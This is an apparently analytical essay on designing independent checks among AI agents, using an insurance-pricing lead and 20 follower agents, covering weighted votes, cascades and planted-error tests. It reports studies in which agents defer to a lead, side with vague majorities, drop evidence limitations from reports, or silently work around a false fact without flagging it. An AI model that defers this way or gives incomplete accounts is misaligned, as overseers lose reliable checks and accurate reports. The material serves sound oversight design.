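Suppose a program collects "adequate" or "inadequate" verdicts from agents whose errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The most accurate way to combine the verdicts is a weighted vote, in which an agent that is right with probability p has this weight:

Weight = log(p / (1 − p))

This is the natural logarithm of the agent's odds of being right, or its log-odds. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits the result to Nitzan and Paroush, who published it in 1982. The program adds up the weights on each side and chooses the side with the larger total, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes.

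The lead's odds of being right are 4 to 1, so its weight is 1.39. A follower's odds are 7 to 3, which gives a weight of 0.85. One contrary follower therefore can't outweigh the lead, but two can, because their combined weight is 1.69. When followers disagree with one another, the program should overrule the lead if contrary verdicts outnumber supporting ones by at least two.

Under this rule, when the number of followers is even, their majority decides and the lead breaks ties, just as in an ordinary majority vote that includes the lead. The weights make a difference when the number of followers is odd, because the lead then overrides a majority of one. A more accurate lead would take a larger margin to overrule: three followers if it is right 90% of the time, and four if it is right 95% of the time.

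The table shows the results for the running example. The last column assumes that all 20 followers adopt the combined verdict, so a wrong verdict costs £400,000, including the extra £200,000 for failing together.

| Followers that judge independently | Combined verdict right | Average loss per building |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | £80,000 |
| 2 | 82.6% | £69,600 |
| 4 | 86.3% | £54,600 |
| 6 | 89.2% | £43,000 |
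| 10 | 93.2% | £27,200 |
| 20 | 97.7% | £9,300 |

If each follower judges alone and acts on its own verdict, the average loss is £60,000. It costs less to have just four followers judge independently and all 20 adopt the combined verdict. Followers need to form their judgments independently but can act on a shared verdict.

With all 20 followers judging, the lead adds about one percentage point, because it matters only on the 3% of buildings where the followers split 10–10. All these figures assume independent errors, and followers that share the lead's errors would add less.

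The operator also has to estimate how accurate each agent is. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* notes that the 1982 result assumes known accuracies, and finds that under the standard frequentist approach no rule is optimal when the accuracies are estimated. For example, if the lead was right in 80 of 100 test cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. Two followers who disagree with the lead outweigh it if its accuracy is 72%, but it takes three if its accuracy is 88%.

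### Setting the gain against the cost

A single independent follower doesn't make the verdict more accurate, because it can't outweigh the lead. An operator who tries one check and sees no benefit might wrongly conclude that more checks wouldn't help either. In the example, the first two followers reduce the average loss by £5,200 per follower, the next two by about £7,500, and the last two by about £1,100.

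Whether that is worth paying for depends on how much a wrong shared verdict would cost. Suppose each judgment costs £5. Asking all 20 followers is worthwhile if a wrong verdict costs more than about £1,900. If it costs less than about £310, no fixed number of followers is worth asking. This lower limit scales with the price of a judgment, so buying independent judgments this way isn't worthwhile if each costs more than about 1.6% of what a wrong verdict would cost.

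One follower can be useful if the two kinds of mistake have different costs. Suppose accepting an inadequate price costs three times as much as rejecting an adequate one. The operator should accept only when the price is at least 75% likely to be adequate. If the lead judges the price adequate, that probability is 80%, which is high enough to accept, but a follower who disagrees lowers it to 63%, so the operator should reject the price.

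The operator can save money by asking followers one at a time. Suppose a program stops as soon as supporting verdicts are one ahead or contrary verdicts are four ahead. At either point, the answer the program returns is roughly 90% likely to be right. On 62% of buildings, the first follower agrees with the lead and the program stops there. The final verdict is right 90.0% of the time and takes an average of 2.8 judgments, whereas a fixed group of six is right 89.2% of the time. The program shouldn't tell followers their place in the queue, because a follower that knew it was fourth could infer that earlier ones had disagreed with the lead.

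If the followers differ in reliability, asking the most reliable ones first may not be best. In *Sequential Cheap Talk Consultation and the Optimal Ordering of Experts*, Le Quement, Rivas and Kawamura (2025) studied a decision maker who pays to read each opinion, when some advisers are biased. They found that the best order is partly random, so more reliable advisers don't always come first.

Another option is to spend the money on one better agent. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2001), in *Information aggregation in debate*, prove that a single expert leads to the best decisions among groups with the same total weight. Two followers together weigh as much as one agent that is right 84.5% of the time. Adding that agent to the lead would raise accuracy to 84.5%, while adding the two followers would raise it to 82.6%. The single agent is the better choice only if the price of an agent rises no faster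 than its weight.

### Long sequences of decisions on one question

Sometimes decisions can't wait for a vote. Hundreds of agents might have to decide one after another whether to trust the same flood map, with each decision taking effect immediately. If each agent sees the earlier decisions, an information cascade can form. At least one agent then has to judge independently for the benefit of later agents.

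Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, examined what happens when a planner forces some agents to decide early, using only their own evidence. Later agents can then learn from several separate decisions, but the early ones cannot learn from others. A firm can use the same approach to sell a product, and Sgroi suggests that this helps explain why firms run promotions.

Sgroi's early deciders have no lead, but the same trade-off arises when there is one. Suppose some of the 20 followers make final decisions alone, and the rest then adopt a verdict that combines those decisions with the lead's. The best number of early deciders is five. They are right 70% of the time and the other 15 are right 88.1% of the time, for an average of 83.6%, compared with 80% if everyone copies the lead. If early deciders could later switch to the combined verdict, they would lose nothing by judging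 first. All 20 should then judge alone first, and everyone would end up right 97.7% of the time. Operators should therefore let followers record a judgment before they have to act on it, where the work allows.

When early decisions are final and the sequence is long, the number of agents that judge alone should grow much more slowly than the group. *How fragile are information cascades?* (Peres, Rácz and colleagues, 2018) derives how quickly the error rate can fall. In its model, the agent in position t ignores the others with some probability and otherwise makes the best use of everything it can see. Agents know these probabilities but can't tell which earlier agents judged alone.

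The best error rate falls in proportion to 1/t. To get close to it, agent t should use only its own evidence with probability c/t, or always if c/t is more than 1. (This c is a constant, not the covariance from the earlier formula.) For agents that are right with probability p, the constants are:

k = p / (1 − p)

g = (k − 1) / log k

κ = 1 / (1 + g × (log g − 1))

c = κ / (1 − p)

The long-run error rate is about κ/t, where κ is the Greek letter kappa. At 70% accuracy, k is 7/3 and g is 1.574. This gives κ = 1 / (1 − 0.8602), or about 7.15, and c = 7.15 / 0.3, or about 24. The 100th agent should therefore judge alone 24% of the time and would be wrong about 7% of the time. For the 1,000th, the figures are 2.4% and 0.7%.

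The probability that an agent judges alone has to fall, because an agent that does so is wrong 30% of the time, however much the others have learned. But it can't fall too fast, because only agents that judge alone can expose a wrong cascade. Between the 24th agent and the 1,000th, about 89 judge alone. About 27 of them will contradict the prevailing answer if it is right and about 63 if it is wrong, so later agents can tell which is the case by counting the dissents. The constant c balances the mistakes that agents make by judging alone against the risk that a wrong cascade survives.

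For the first 23 agents, c/t is more than 1, so everyone in a group of 20 should judge alone. If those judgments were also their final decisions, each of the 20 would have 70% accuracy, and only later agents would benefit. The theorem doesn't include a lead, and it concerns the error rate of agents far along the sequence, not the total number of mistakes in a small group. Peres and colleagues leave open which schedule minimizes total mistakes and what happens if agents don't know the probabilities. For 20 followers with a lead, the calculations above are a better guide. In a sequence of hundreds, the lead would matter little, since its verdict carries only as much weight as those of 1.6 followers.

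No other arrangement can do fundamentally better over the long run. Wan and colleagues proved that the number of wrong decisions must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the group's size. This holds no matter who sees whom, even if a planner who knows the whole network tells each agent when to rely on its own evidence.

Overconfident agents can break cascades without a planner. Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that this could explain why overconfidence persists among people. Overconfident people make more mistakes, but their choices reveal their own evidence to everyone else. In a simple case from Bikhchandani and colleagues, only the second agent slightly overrates its evidence, so it acts on that evidence when it would otherwise have tossed a coin. If each agent's own evidence is right 70% of the time, this raises later agents'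 accuracy from 75.3% to 80.6%.

However, slight overconfidence has no effect when the lead is strong. If the lead is right 80% of the time and a follower's own evidence is right 70% of the time, the follower will contradict the lead only if it believes its evidence is right more than 80% of the time. It would then be wrong in 63% of their disagreements. According to Peres and colleagues, moderate overconfidence also leaves some wrong cascades in place indefinitely, and only agents that ignore the others completely are sure to end them. An operator can instruct some AI followers to ignore the others without making them misjudge their own accuracy.

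Agents could also deliberately go against the crowd to help the group. Smith and Sørensen (2005) show in *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation* that agents who care about later members should lean towards less popular choices, so that their decisions reveal more of their own evidence. Under an extra assumption about how the strength of evidence varies, they should lean further against a choice as it becomes more popular. If there is a limit to how strong evidence can be, the group can still settle on a wrong answer unless it values later decisions as much as present ones.

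### When followers should speak

Timing determines how much of the followers' evidence reaches the final verdict. The table compares the options for one building in the running example, assuming that tied followers report their own evidence. The last column shows the number of follower judgments that can still affect the verdict.

| Arrangement | Verdict right | Follower judgments used, on average |
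|---|---|---|
| The lead speaks first and everyone copies it | 80.0% | 0 |
| Followers speak openly in turn, and the lead speaks last | 84.5% | 3.4 |
| One follower speaks, then the lead, then the other followers in turn | 85.9% | 1.7 |
| Five random followers judge without seeing the lead's verdict | 88.1% | 5 |
| A program privately asks one follower at a time | 90.0% | 2.8 |
| All 20 followers commit before the lead speaks | 97.7% | 20 |

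Letting the lead speak first is safe only if the lead outweighs all the followers combined. Ottaviani and Sørensen call such an expert decisive. When one expert is decisive, any speaking order leads to the best decision, because nobody else's evidence could change it. If the most accurate expert isn't decisive but speaks first, evidence that could have corrected its mistakes never emerges. The lead here isn't decisive, because its weight of 1.39 is far below the followers' total of 16.9.

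Having the lead speak last avoids this problem, but the followers can then start a cascade before the lead speaks. Once two followers have agreed, the odds that they are right are 5.4 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the lead, so the lead's verdict can no longer change the result. The group does slightly better if the lead speaks second, while its evidence can still affect the result.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show the same weakness with four experts who are right about 62%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. The three weaker experts have evidence for "adequate", which together outweighs the strongest expert's evidence against it. If they speak from weakest to strongest, the first two agree, so the third would say "adequate" whatever its evidence, and the others learn nothing from its verdict. The strongest expert then outweighs the first two, and the group wrongly chooses "inadequate". If the strongest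 speaks third and the 74% expert speaks last, the 74% expert's evidence still counts, and the group chooses "adequate".

Having everyone commit before seeing any other verdict avoids both problems. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, this makes full use of the evidence when both answers start out equally likely. It can fail when one answer is much more common. If 90% of prices are adequate, a follower whose evidence points to "inadequate" will still consider "adequate" 79% likely. All 20 followers could then answer "adequate" regardless of their evidence. The operator should therefore ask each follower which answer its own evidence favours, and have the program factor in the starting odds once.

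Collecting verdicts after the first agent has spoken may add very little information. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that groups of small models agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of at least 70 billion parameters, agreement exceeded 99.9% and groups corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. The paper attributes this to the first agent's decision passing through the group unchanged. But shared errors could also produce some of this agreement, and the experiments on songs and audit estimates found that more capable models were less easily influenced. Having each agent commit to a verdict before seeing the first agent's would help separate these explanations, because it shows what each would have said alone.

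The Sanhedrin heard junior judges first to protect their independence, though commentators disagreed about what threatened it. *Whose Opinion Is It Really?* (Bernard, 2018) quotes two of them. Maimonides wrote that once the senior judge had spoken, the others would be forbidden to disagree, while Israel Lifschitz thought they would be too embarrassed. These reasons concern obedience and shame, not the weight of the senior judge's evidence. Hearing from AI followers first could help for a similar reason, since they may treat a coordinator's opinion as an instruction.

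The order of a formal vote makes little difference if everyone already knows how the others will vote. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an account of the US Supreme Court, where the justices give their views in descending order of seniority. They used to vote afterwards in the opposite order, largely to avoid pressuring junior colleagues. More recently, the opening comments have usually revealed each justice's vote, making a separate vote unnecessary. Follower agents likewise need to commit to their judgments before the lead shares any opinion, including in its description of the task.

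A follower that has already seen the lead's verdict shouldn't count as a separate vote. Hadran's *Sanhedrin 36* describes a similar rule for capital cases from the Tosefta, an early collection of Jewish law, under which a teacher and student count as one vote because the teacher influences the student.

When asking all 20 followers costs too much, the operator can choose a few at random for each building and hide the lead's verdict from them. Smith and Sørensen note that Banerjee proposed a similar remedy for herding, in which early individuals can't see others' choices. Random selection also makes it harder for anyone submitting cases to predict who will check them. Over time, the operator can see how each follower judges with and without the lead's verdict, and so keep measuring deference during normal work.

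The operator can also concentrate the checks on the cases where errors cost the most. Suppose a wrong shared verdict costs £400,000 on each of 100 large buildings and £20,000 on each of 900 small ones, and the operator can run 2,000 follower judgments. Using two on every building leaves an expected loss of about £10.1 million. Using 20 on each large building and none on the small ones reduces it to about £4.5 million, even though the small buildings then rely entirely on the lead.

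The Sanhedrin's rules also gave extra protection in the most serious cases. According to *Tractate Sanhedrin* (1919), Herbert Danby's translation, three judges heard a non-capital case, and the eldest gave an opinion first. A capital case required 23 judges, and those at the side spoke first. A majority of one could acquit, but a conviction required a majority of two.

To concentrate checks this way, the operator has to identify the costly cases without relying on the lead. If the lead decides which buildings are important enough to check, it could undervalue a building and so exempt it from the check that would have caught the mistake. A program can instead select cases by a figure that the lead doesn't produce, such as the sum insured on the broker's slip.

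## Making a check independent and getting its result acted on

Hiding the lead's verdict stops a follower from copying it, but the follower can still make the same mistake for the same reason. Most of the figures in the last section are for independent errors, so they are upper limits on what extra judgments can add. Here, a checker is a follower whose judgment the operator uses to test the lead's. How much a checker adds in practice depends on how much it has in common with the lead and on whether anyone acts when the two disagree.

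### When agreement adds evidence

Philosophers have asked how much a layperson should care about the number of experts on each side of a dispute. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Each follower is as reliable as the guru, but their agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe the guru. A follower who agrees only some of the time also adds no further reason if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls this follower a "non-discriminating reflector".

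Applied to a lead and a checker, Goldman's test compares two probabilities:

Value of agreement = chance the checker agrees when the lead is right / chance it agrees when the lead is wrong

Multiplying the lead's odds of being right by this ratio gives the odds after the checker agrees. A ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The same calculation works for objections, using the chances of objecting instead of agreeing. The table applies the test to a lead that is right 80% of the time.

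| Checker | Agrees when the lead is right | Agrees when the lead is wrong | Lead right, if the checker agrees | Lead right, if the checker objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges alone, with independent errors | 70% | 30% | 90% | 63% |
| Judges alone, but shares 60% of the lead's mistakes | 77.5% | 60% | 84% | 69% |
| Copies the lead on 80% of buildings | 94% | 86% | 81% | 63% |
| Agrees 40% of the time, whatever the truth | 40% | 40% | 80% | 80% |
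| Always copies the lead | 100% | 100% | 80% | – |

Agreement from the checker that copies the lead on 80% of buildings adds about one percentage point. But this checker objects only when it has judged a building independently, so its rare objections carry as much weight as those of a fully independent checker. An operator can therefore discount a deferential checker's agreement and still give its objections full weight.

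Jennifer Lackey objects that people who rely on others are rarely as mindless as the guru's followers. Barnett (2019), in *Belief Dependence*, explains the argument with three students in a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. If Chad first checked some of Beth's work, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his answer adds something to hers. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. If Chad copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing, but she blames his irrationality rather than his dependence on Beth.

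Barnett replies with a case in which nobody copies and everyone is rational. One person judges the sex of a chicken from its head movements, while millions of others judge it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and everyone applies them perfectly. If the methods disagree about a chicken, the millions count for no more than the one person, because anyone who knew one of their answers could predict the rest. Similarly, twenty followers that run on the same model count for little more than one.

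Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. He also gives a qualified defence of siding with the larger number of experts. The dispute matters most to someone who can't find out how the experts formed their views. An operator is better placed, because they can run followers on cases with known answers and measure both probabilities in Goldman's ratio.

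Lackey's point is still useful to an operator who hasn't measured the lead's general reliability, because a follower that has vetted the lead provides evidence of it. But if 20 followers all vetted the lead by reading the same record of its past results, they provide no more evidence than one would.

### When two objections make the verdict worse

Suppose the operator overrules the lead whenever two checkers both object. If all errors are independent, this rule raises accuracy from 80% to 82.6%. Now suppose each checker is still right on 70% of buildings overall, but wrong on 60% of those the lead gets wrong. The two checkers' errors are otherwise unrelated.

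Over 1,000 buildings, the lead makes 200 mistakes and each checker shares 120 of them. Each checker makes 300 mistakes in total, so the other 180 fall on the 800 buildings that the lead gets right, which is a rate of 22.5%. Overruling the lead then has these effects:

Mistakes corrected = 200 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 32

Right verdicts overturned = 800 × 0.225 × 0.225 = 40.5

Accuracy falls to about 79.2%, lower than the lead's alone. The checkers are as accurate overall as before, but more of their mistakes now coincide with the lead's.

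An ordinary amount of overlap is enough to cause this. The correlation between the lead's errors and each checker's is about 0.33, lower than six of the seven correlations measured between AI agents in the earlier table. With these accuracies, overruling the lead improves accuracy only if each checker catches more than half of the lead's mistakes. Adding a third checker and requiring all three to object raises accuracy to only 80.4%.

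The two checkers are too similar to the lead to outvote it, but their objections can still help if they lead to a closer look instead of an automatic reversal. Suppose an examiner, who might be a human underwriter, is right 95% of the time and studies every building where at least one checker objects to the lead's verdict. The examiner would study about 448 of the 1,000 buildings, and the final verdicts would be right 90.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% if the 448 buildings were chosen at random.

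### Removing the sources of dependence

A check loses its independence most directly when the checker sees the lead's conclusion. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) tested 23 open-weight models, first alone and then with scripted answers from other models. Of the questions they had answered correctly alone, the models switched to a single peer's wrong answer on 11.2% of broad-knowledge questions, 36.5% of difficult science questions and 42.5% of questions that asked them to recall a fact. They switched most often when they could not check the answer themselves.

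Telling a model to think harder after it has seen the verdict is a poor substitute for hiding the verdict. Qu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful switches only when all the peers were wrong. Asking models to reflect on their answers made them less likely to change those answers in either direction. The checker should record its reasons when it commits to its verdict. If it then reads the lead's argument and looks for flaws, its later agreement can also add evidence. Goldman gives a similar example of someone who agrees with an expert only after hearing the expert's reasons and considering objections the expert missed.

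Shared documents are harder to deal with, because a checker can reach its own judgment and still rely on the same faulty flood map. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, describe two experts who each base a belief on the same new book. Hearing from both is better than hearing from one, since each applies their own expertise to the book. But their expertise may not reveal a false measurement in it.

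The remedy is to give at least one checker a different source, such as past flood claims on the street, and to have a program collect that checker's findings. Discussion alone may not bring the evidence out. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which groups of agents did not reliably combine decisive evidence when members held it privately. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of three agents with groups of people on a card-choosing logic puzzle. When only one member had initially chosen a card, the AI groups were more likely than the human groups to never mention that card.

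Using a different model for the checker addresses another source of dependence, but only if the two models answer differently. Tak and colleagues found that mixing models improved a group's average score by making the first answers more varied, and had no further effect once they accounted for this variety. In groups of three where no member started with the right answer, the average score rose by about 10 points if all three first answers were the same and by 18 if all three were different. An operator should therefore choose a checker based on how it answers questions the lead is known to get wrong, rather than on which company made it.

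Variety also had a drawback. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, the group's final average was below that agent's starting score in about half of the runs. A minority's right answer usually survived only if an agent repeated it early in the discussion. A program that collects the first answers before any discussion keeps the minority view on record.

A checker's label can matter as well as the model behind it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that coordinating agents could favour a checker labelled as their own model family over one from another family, and that hiding such labels was the most consistent remedy they tested.

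The lead can also influence a checker through the question it asks. If it asks, "Is this price adequate for a warehouse outside the flood zone?", a checker can answer correctly and still confirm the lead's mistake about the flood zone. Telling a checker how its answer will be used can also bias the answer. Xie and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which a label's intended use biased the label a model gave.

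A program should send the checker the broker's original request, with instructions that the lead didn't write. Sending the original request also protects against a coordinator that garbles the task, as CaptainAgent's manager sometimes did. Asking the checker for its own price is better than asking whether the lead's price is adequate, because the checker then has to decide for itself which risks matter.

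### How senior agents treat objections

Even an independent objection is useful only if the agent making the final decision gives it proper weight. To test whether agents do this, Xie and colleagues had eight models act as senior officials in three institutions. One task was to decide whether a scientific conference should accept a paper. An agent acting as area chair read the paper, four reviews and the writers' response, then made a recommendation. A second agent, the program chair, read the same material and the recommendation, then made the final decision.

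The researchers used 118 real papers but replaced the reviews of each with three vague ones arguing against the conference's actual decision and one detailed one arguing for it. The program chair sided with the vague majority in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. When the instructions listed the chair's duties, including a warning against merely counting votes, the average fell to 28%.

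These percentages overstate how much the chairs were counting votes, because even agents judging the paper alone, without reviews, disagreed with the conference's decision 31% of the time. The vague majority therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points of the 48%, and the list of duties removed those 17 points.

Further tests suggest that agents consider both how detailed the reviews are and how many are on each side. When two detailed reviews faced two vague ones, the agents favoured the detailed side. But in tests with 30 papers and four models, as the vague majority grew from 2–1 to 3–1 and then 4–1, the share of decisions that followed it rose from 28% to 53% and then 62%. Removing the numerical scores made little difference, so the agents were responding to what the reviews argued. If a lead has 20 followers, many copied verdicts could outweigh one objection that cites the flood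 report.

Adding a second senior agent hardly helped. The program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases, although it could read everything the area chair had read. Even when it was instructed to override recommendations that only tallied votes, it agreed in 891 of 939 cases. A second level of approval can therefore add very little if the second agent sees the first one's recommendation before deciding.

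In another task, an agent acted as the chair of a UK parliamentary committee and wrote a report on evidence from witnesses. The researchers had added two limitations, such as a small sample, to certain claims. The agents dropped both limitations from 47% of the claims they cited, and from 33% when the instructions listed their duties. The exact rate is uncertain because human annotators disagreed widely about what counted as dropping a limitation. Still, whoever settles a disagreement should read the checker's original objection rather than the lead's summary of it.

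It's also unclear how much one dissenter helps others resist a wrong majority. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, people conformed about 32% of the time when everyone else gave the same wrong answer, but only 5.5% of the time when one other person answered correctly. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found no such drop across 12 models, which conformed 13.3% of the time without a correct dissenter and 14.1% with one. But Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter reduced conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on broad-knowledge questions.

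Model size may explain part of the difference. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, an ally made large models conform slightly less and some smaller ones conform more. All of Hussain and Nielbo's models had at least 14 billion parameters. An operator can't rely on a single objector to persuade the other followers, so an objection must be able to take effect without their support.

### The price of standing firm

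Telling followers not to conform can also make them less likely to accept valid corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of wording a prompt to reduce conformity. They measured resistance, the share of right answers that a model keeps when its peers are wrong, and receptivity, the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers are right. On average, every method that clearly increased resistance also reduced receptivity.

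The strongest published method, which asked models to reflect, raised resistance on broad-knowledge questions by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3. The researchers had written another prompt specifically to avoid this trade-off, telling the model to decide on the merits and change its answer only for a reason it could name. That prompt raised resistance by 4.9 points but still lowered receptivity by 10.7.

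In the running example, a follower with the models' original rates (74.9% resistance and 59.6% receptivity) would be right 80.8% of the time after seeing the lead's verdict. The reflection prompt would lower this to 78.2%, but when the lead was wrong, about eight of the 20 followers would be wrong instead of between nine and ten. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because the models were responding to four unanimous peers rather than one lead. For a follower that is right 70% of the time, exchanging receptivity for resistance at this rate improves accuracy only if the lead is right less than about 55% of the time.

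Asking models to work through the question before answering, with their peers' answers still visible, sometimes avoided the trade-off. In the 20 subjects where a model could derive the answer, such as mathematics and physics, resistance rose by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that depended mainly on recall, neither changed significantly. The researchers divided the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across their datasets, but someone who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

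Hussain and Nielbo conclude that a follower needs some way to check the answer for itself. They expect that looking up a source or using a tool would work better than reasoning alone, though they haven't tested this. The underwriting followers would open the flood map or recalculate the price.

The same research is evidence against appointing an agent to disagree with everything. A method called Devil's Advocate, which added a second wrong answer to the discussion, had no clear effect on resistance. By Goldman's test, an agent that always objects is as uninformative as one that always agrees, because it is equally likely to object whether the lead is right or wrong.

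The wording of an objection also affects whether agents accept it. Models were less likely to adopt a wrong answer when peers said they were certain of it than when peers simply stated it, and slightly more likely when peers gave a one-line reason. Checkers should therefore give reasons, but someone has to verify them, since a wrong reason can also persuade.

### Giving someone the authority to act

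A team can have all the evidence it needs and fail to act on it, as happened in most of the failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* where something had contradicted the error. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied one possible cause in *Aligning AI Teams*. They call it diffusion of responsibility, where each agent keeps to its own task and leaves problems with the whole system to others.

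In the main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. In some runs one agent did all the work, and in others a manager divided it among eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most five for the remaining two.

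The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix the problem once they noticed it. Across all the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviours, the difference fell to four points. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the runs in which agents tested the program may also have differed in other ways. In a second experiment, on recommending news articles, the behaviours explained much less of the gap.

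Several obvious remedies didn't reliably help in the sepsis experiment: telling every programmer that it was personally responsible, requiring programmers to report concerns to the manager, and having agents review one another's work. The reviews didn't reliably help even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out what the whole system had to do to be safe and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Appointing a safety lead without the document was the next most reliable. In a separate experiment on consulting proposals, the equivalent agent was outside the normal chain of delegation. For Claude Opus 4.1, adding this agent made the proposals more ethical than a single agent's.

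These results are about responsibility and don't measure accuracy. The safety score in the sepsis experiment was the share of cases caught, so a program that treated everyone would have scored 100%. A named safety lead may make a team more cautious without making it better at telling which patients have sepsis. All the models were from Anthropic, and no lead agent gave the teams a wrong verdict. The safety document barely changed how often agents tested the program, and seems to have worked by making their separate decisions more cautious. Mistakes in such a document could presumably spread just as easily, so the safety lead's instructions and conclusions need checking too.

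### A procedure for disagreements

An operator can't simply let any follower stop a decision whenever it disagrees. If 20 followers each have a 30% chance of being wrong, at least one will object to a correct verdict more than 99.9% of the time. Objections therefore need to cite something that another agent or a person can check. For the warehouse, the procedure could work like this:

1. Any follower can pause the decision by identifying a specific conflict, such as "the report says the site is outside the flood zone, but page 12 of the survey puts it inside". A follower with only a different overall impression records its verdict without pausing anything.
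2. A program sends the objection, in its original words, to a named examiner who doesn't report to the lead. The examiner can be an agent or a person, but needs the authority to change or cancel the decision. The lead can respond but can't lift the pause.
3. The examiner reads the original documents and records a view before seeing how many followers support each side. If the survey itself is in dispute, the examiner consults a source that neither side has used, such as the official flood register.
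4. If the evidence doesn't settle the question by a deadline, the decision goes to the safer default. For an insurer, this might mean declining the building or taking a smaller share. Actions that nobody can undo, such as paying out money, wait for a person.
5. If the lead was wrong, the examiner corrects the report and any summary that repeats it, and a program reruns every decision that relied on the mistake. The examiner also records why each rejected objection failed.

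If no document can settle the question, the examiner can use measured error rates. A checker that shares 60% of the lead's mistakes objects to 40% of its wrong verdicts and 22.5% of its right ones, so each objection multiplies the odds that the lead is wrong by about 1.8. Two objections multiply them by about 3.2, which is not enough to outweigh the lead's 4 to 1 odds of being right. Before multiplying the odds, the operator needs to check that the checkers don't also share mistakes with each other.

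### Planting errors to test the arrangement

The surest way to test this is to put known errors into the lead's output and see what happens. The operator should use copies of past cases, so that no planted error can affect a real decision, and should include an unaltered version of each case for comparison. If a checker objects to 75% of the altered reports and 70% of the unaltered ones, its objections are almost no evidence of an error.

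Different planted errors test different sources of dependence:

| What the operator changes | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The lead's verdict, while the file stays correct | Whether checkers copy a conclusion they can see |
| A figure in the shared summary, while the original survey stays correct | Whether checkers rely on the same document |
| Nothing: the case is one that the lead really got wrong | Whether checkers make the same mistakes as the lead |
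| The task description, so that it leaves out flood risk | Whether checkers accept the lead's framing |

The test has to include the lead's real mistakes, because invented ones can make a check look far better than it is. If the operator invents mistakes by reversing the lead's verdict on buildings that the lead had judged correctly, the checker that shares 60% of the lead's mistakes will object to 77.5% of the reversed verdicts. But it objects to only 40% of the lead's real mistakes, because it makes the other 60% itself.

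The operator should record how far each error gets. Suppose that out of 100 planted errors, checkers notice 80 and report 60, and the examiner pauses 50 decisions and corrects 45. Of the 55 errors left uncorrected, 40 were never reported, and a better examiner would do little about those.

Xie and colleagues' third task shows why the final answer isn't enough. Agents acting as judges wrote rulings on 120 real US Supreme Court cases. The researchers had put a false statement about the case's history into one side's argument, but the agents also had the correct record. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the false statement as fact. A majority of human annotators confirmed only five of the 15 such rulings they reviewed, so the true rate may be lower.

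But the agents explicitly corrected the error in only 9% of rulings, or 25% when their instructions listed a judge's duties. The other rulings stated the true fact without comment or didn't mention the point. A follower that silently works around a lead's mistake gets its own decision right but leaves the mistake in the report for everyone else.

The low rate of repetition may not carry over to other work, because the models had the correct record in front of them and may also have remembered these cases. In *From Spark to Fire*, by contrast, nearly every agent adopted a plausible but outdated notice. Operators should therefore use cases that a model can't know from training, including some in which the correct fact takes effort to find.

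Like the test for deference, this one needs many cases. A check that catches all 30 planted errors could still miss nearly 10% in the long run. The operator should also repeat the test whenever the lead's model, the checker's model or the instructions change, because any such change can alter which mistakes the lead and checker share.

### Signs that a check has stopped working

A sudden drop in objections is the easiest sign of copying to spot. In the running example, a checker that judges alone with independent errors should object to about 38 of every 100 buildings, give or take ten. If it objects to only eight, it may be copying the lead on about 80% of them. Even if the lead were perfect, a checker that is wrong 30% of the time would object to about 30 verdicts, so a better lead can't explain the drop. The checker could have become much more accurate, which the operator can test on cases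 with known answers.

A checker that objects at a steady rate may still be objecting at random, or only to trivial points. Once the truth is known, the operator should compare how often the checker objected to the lead's right verdicts with how often it objected to the wrong ones. The closer these two rates are, the less useful an objection is as evidence that the lead is wrong.

The examiner's decisions can also reveal a problem. When two fully independent checkers both object, the lead is wrong about 58% of the time. If the examiner sides with the lead in nearly all such cases, either the checkers aren't as good as the operator believed or the examiner is deferring to the lead. The operator could find out which by reopening a random sample of rejected objections with the lead's verdict hidden.

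Logs show whether a checker opened the original documents and whether its reasons mention anything that the lead's report doesn't. A checker has to open the documents to check them, but that isn't enough to make its judgment independent. The agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments typically opened every document they had, and many still followed the vague majority.

If any of these signs appears, the operator should stop counting the checker's agreement as extra evidence until the checker passes a new planted-error test. Until then, the operator should also return any exposure cap it raised because of the check to its earlier level.
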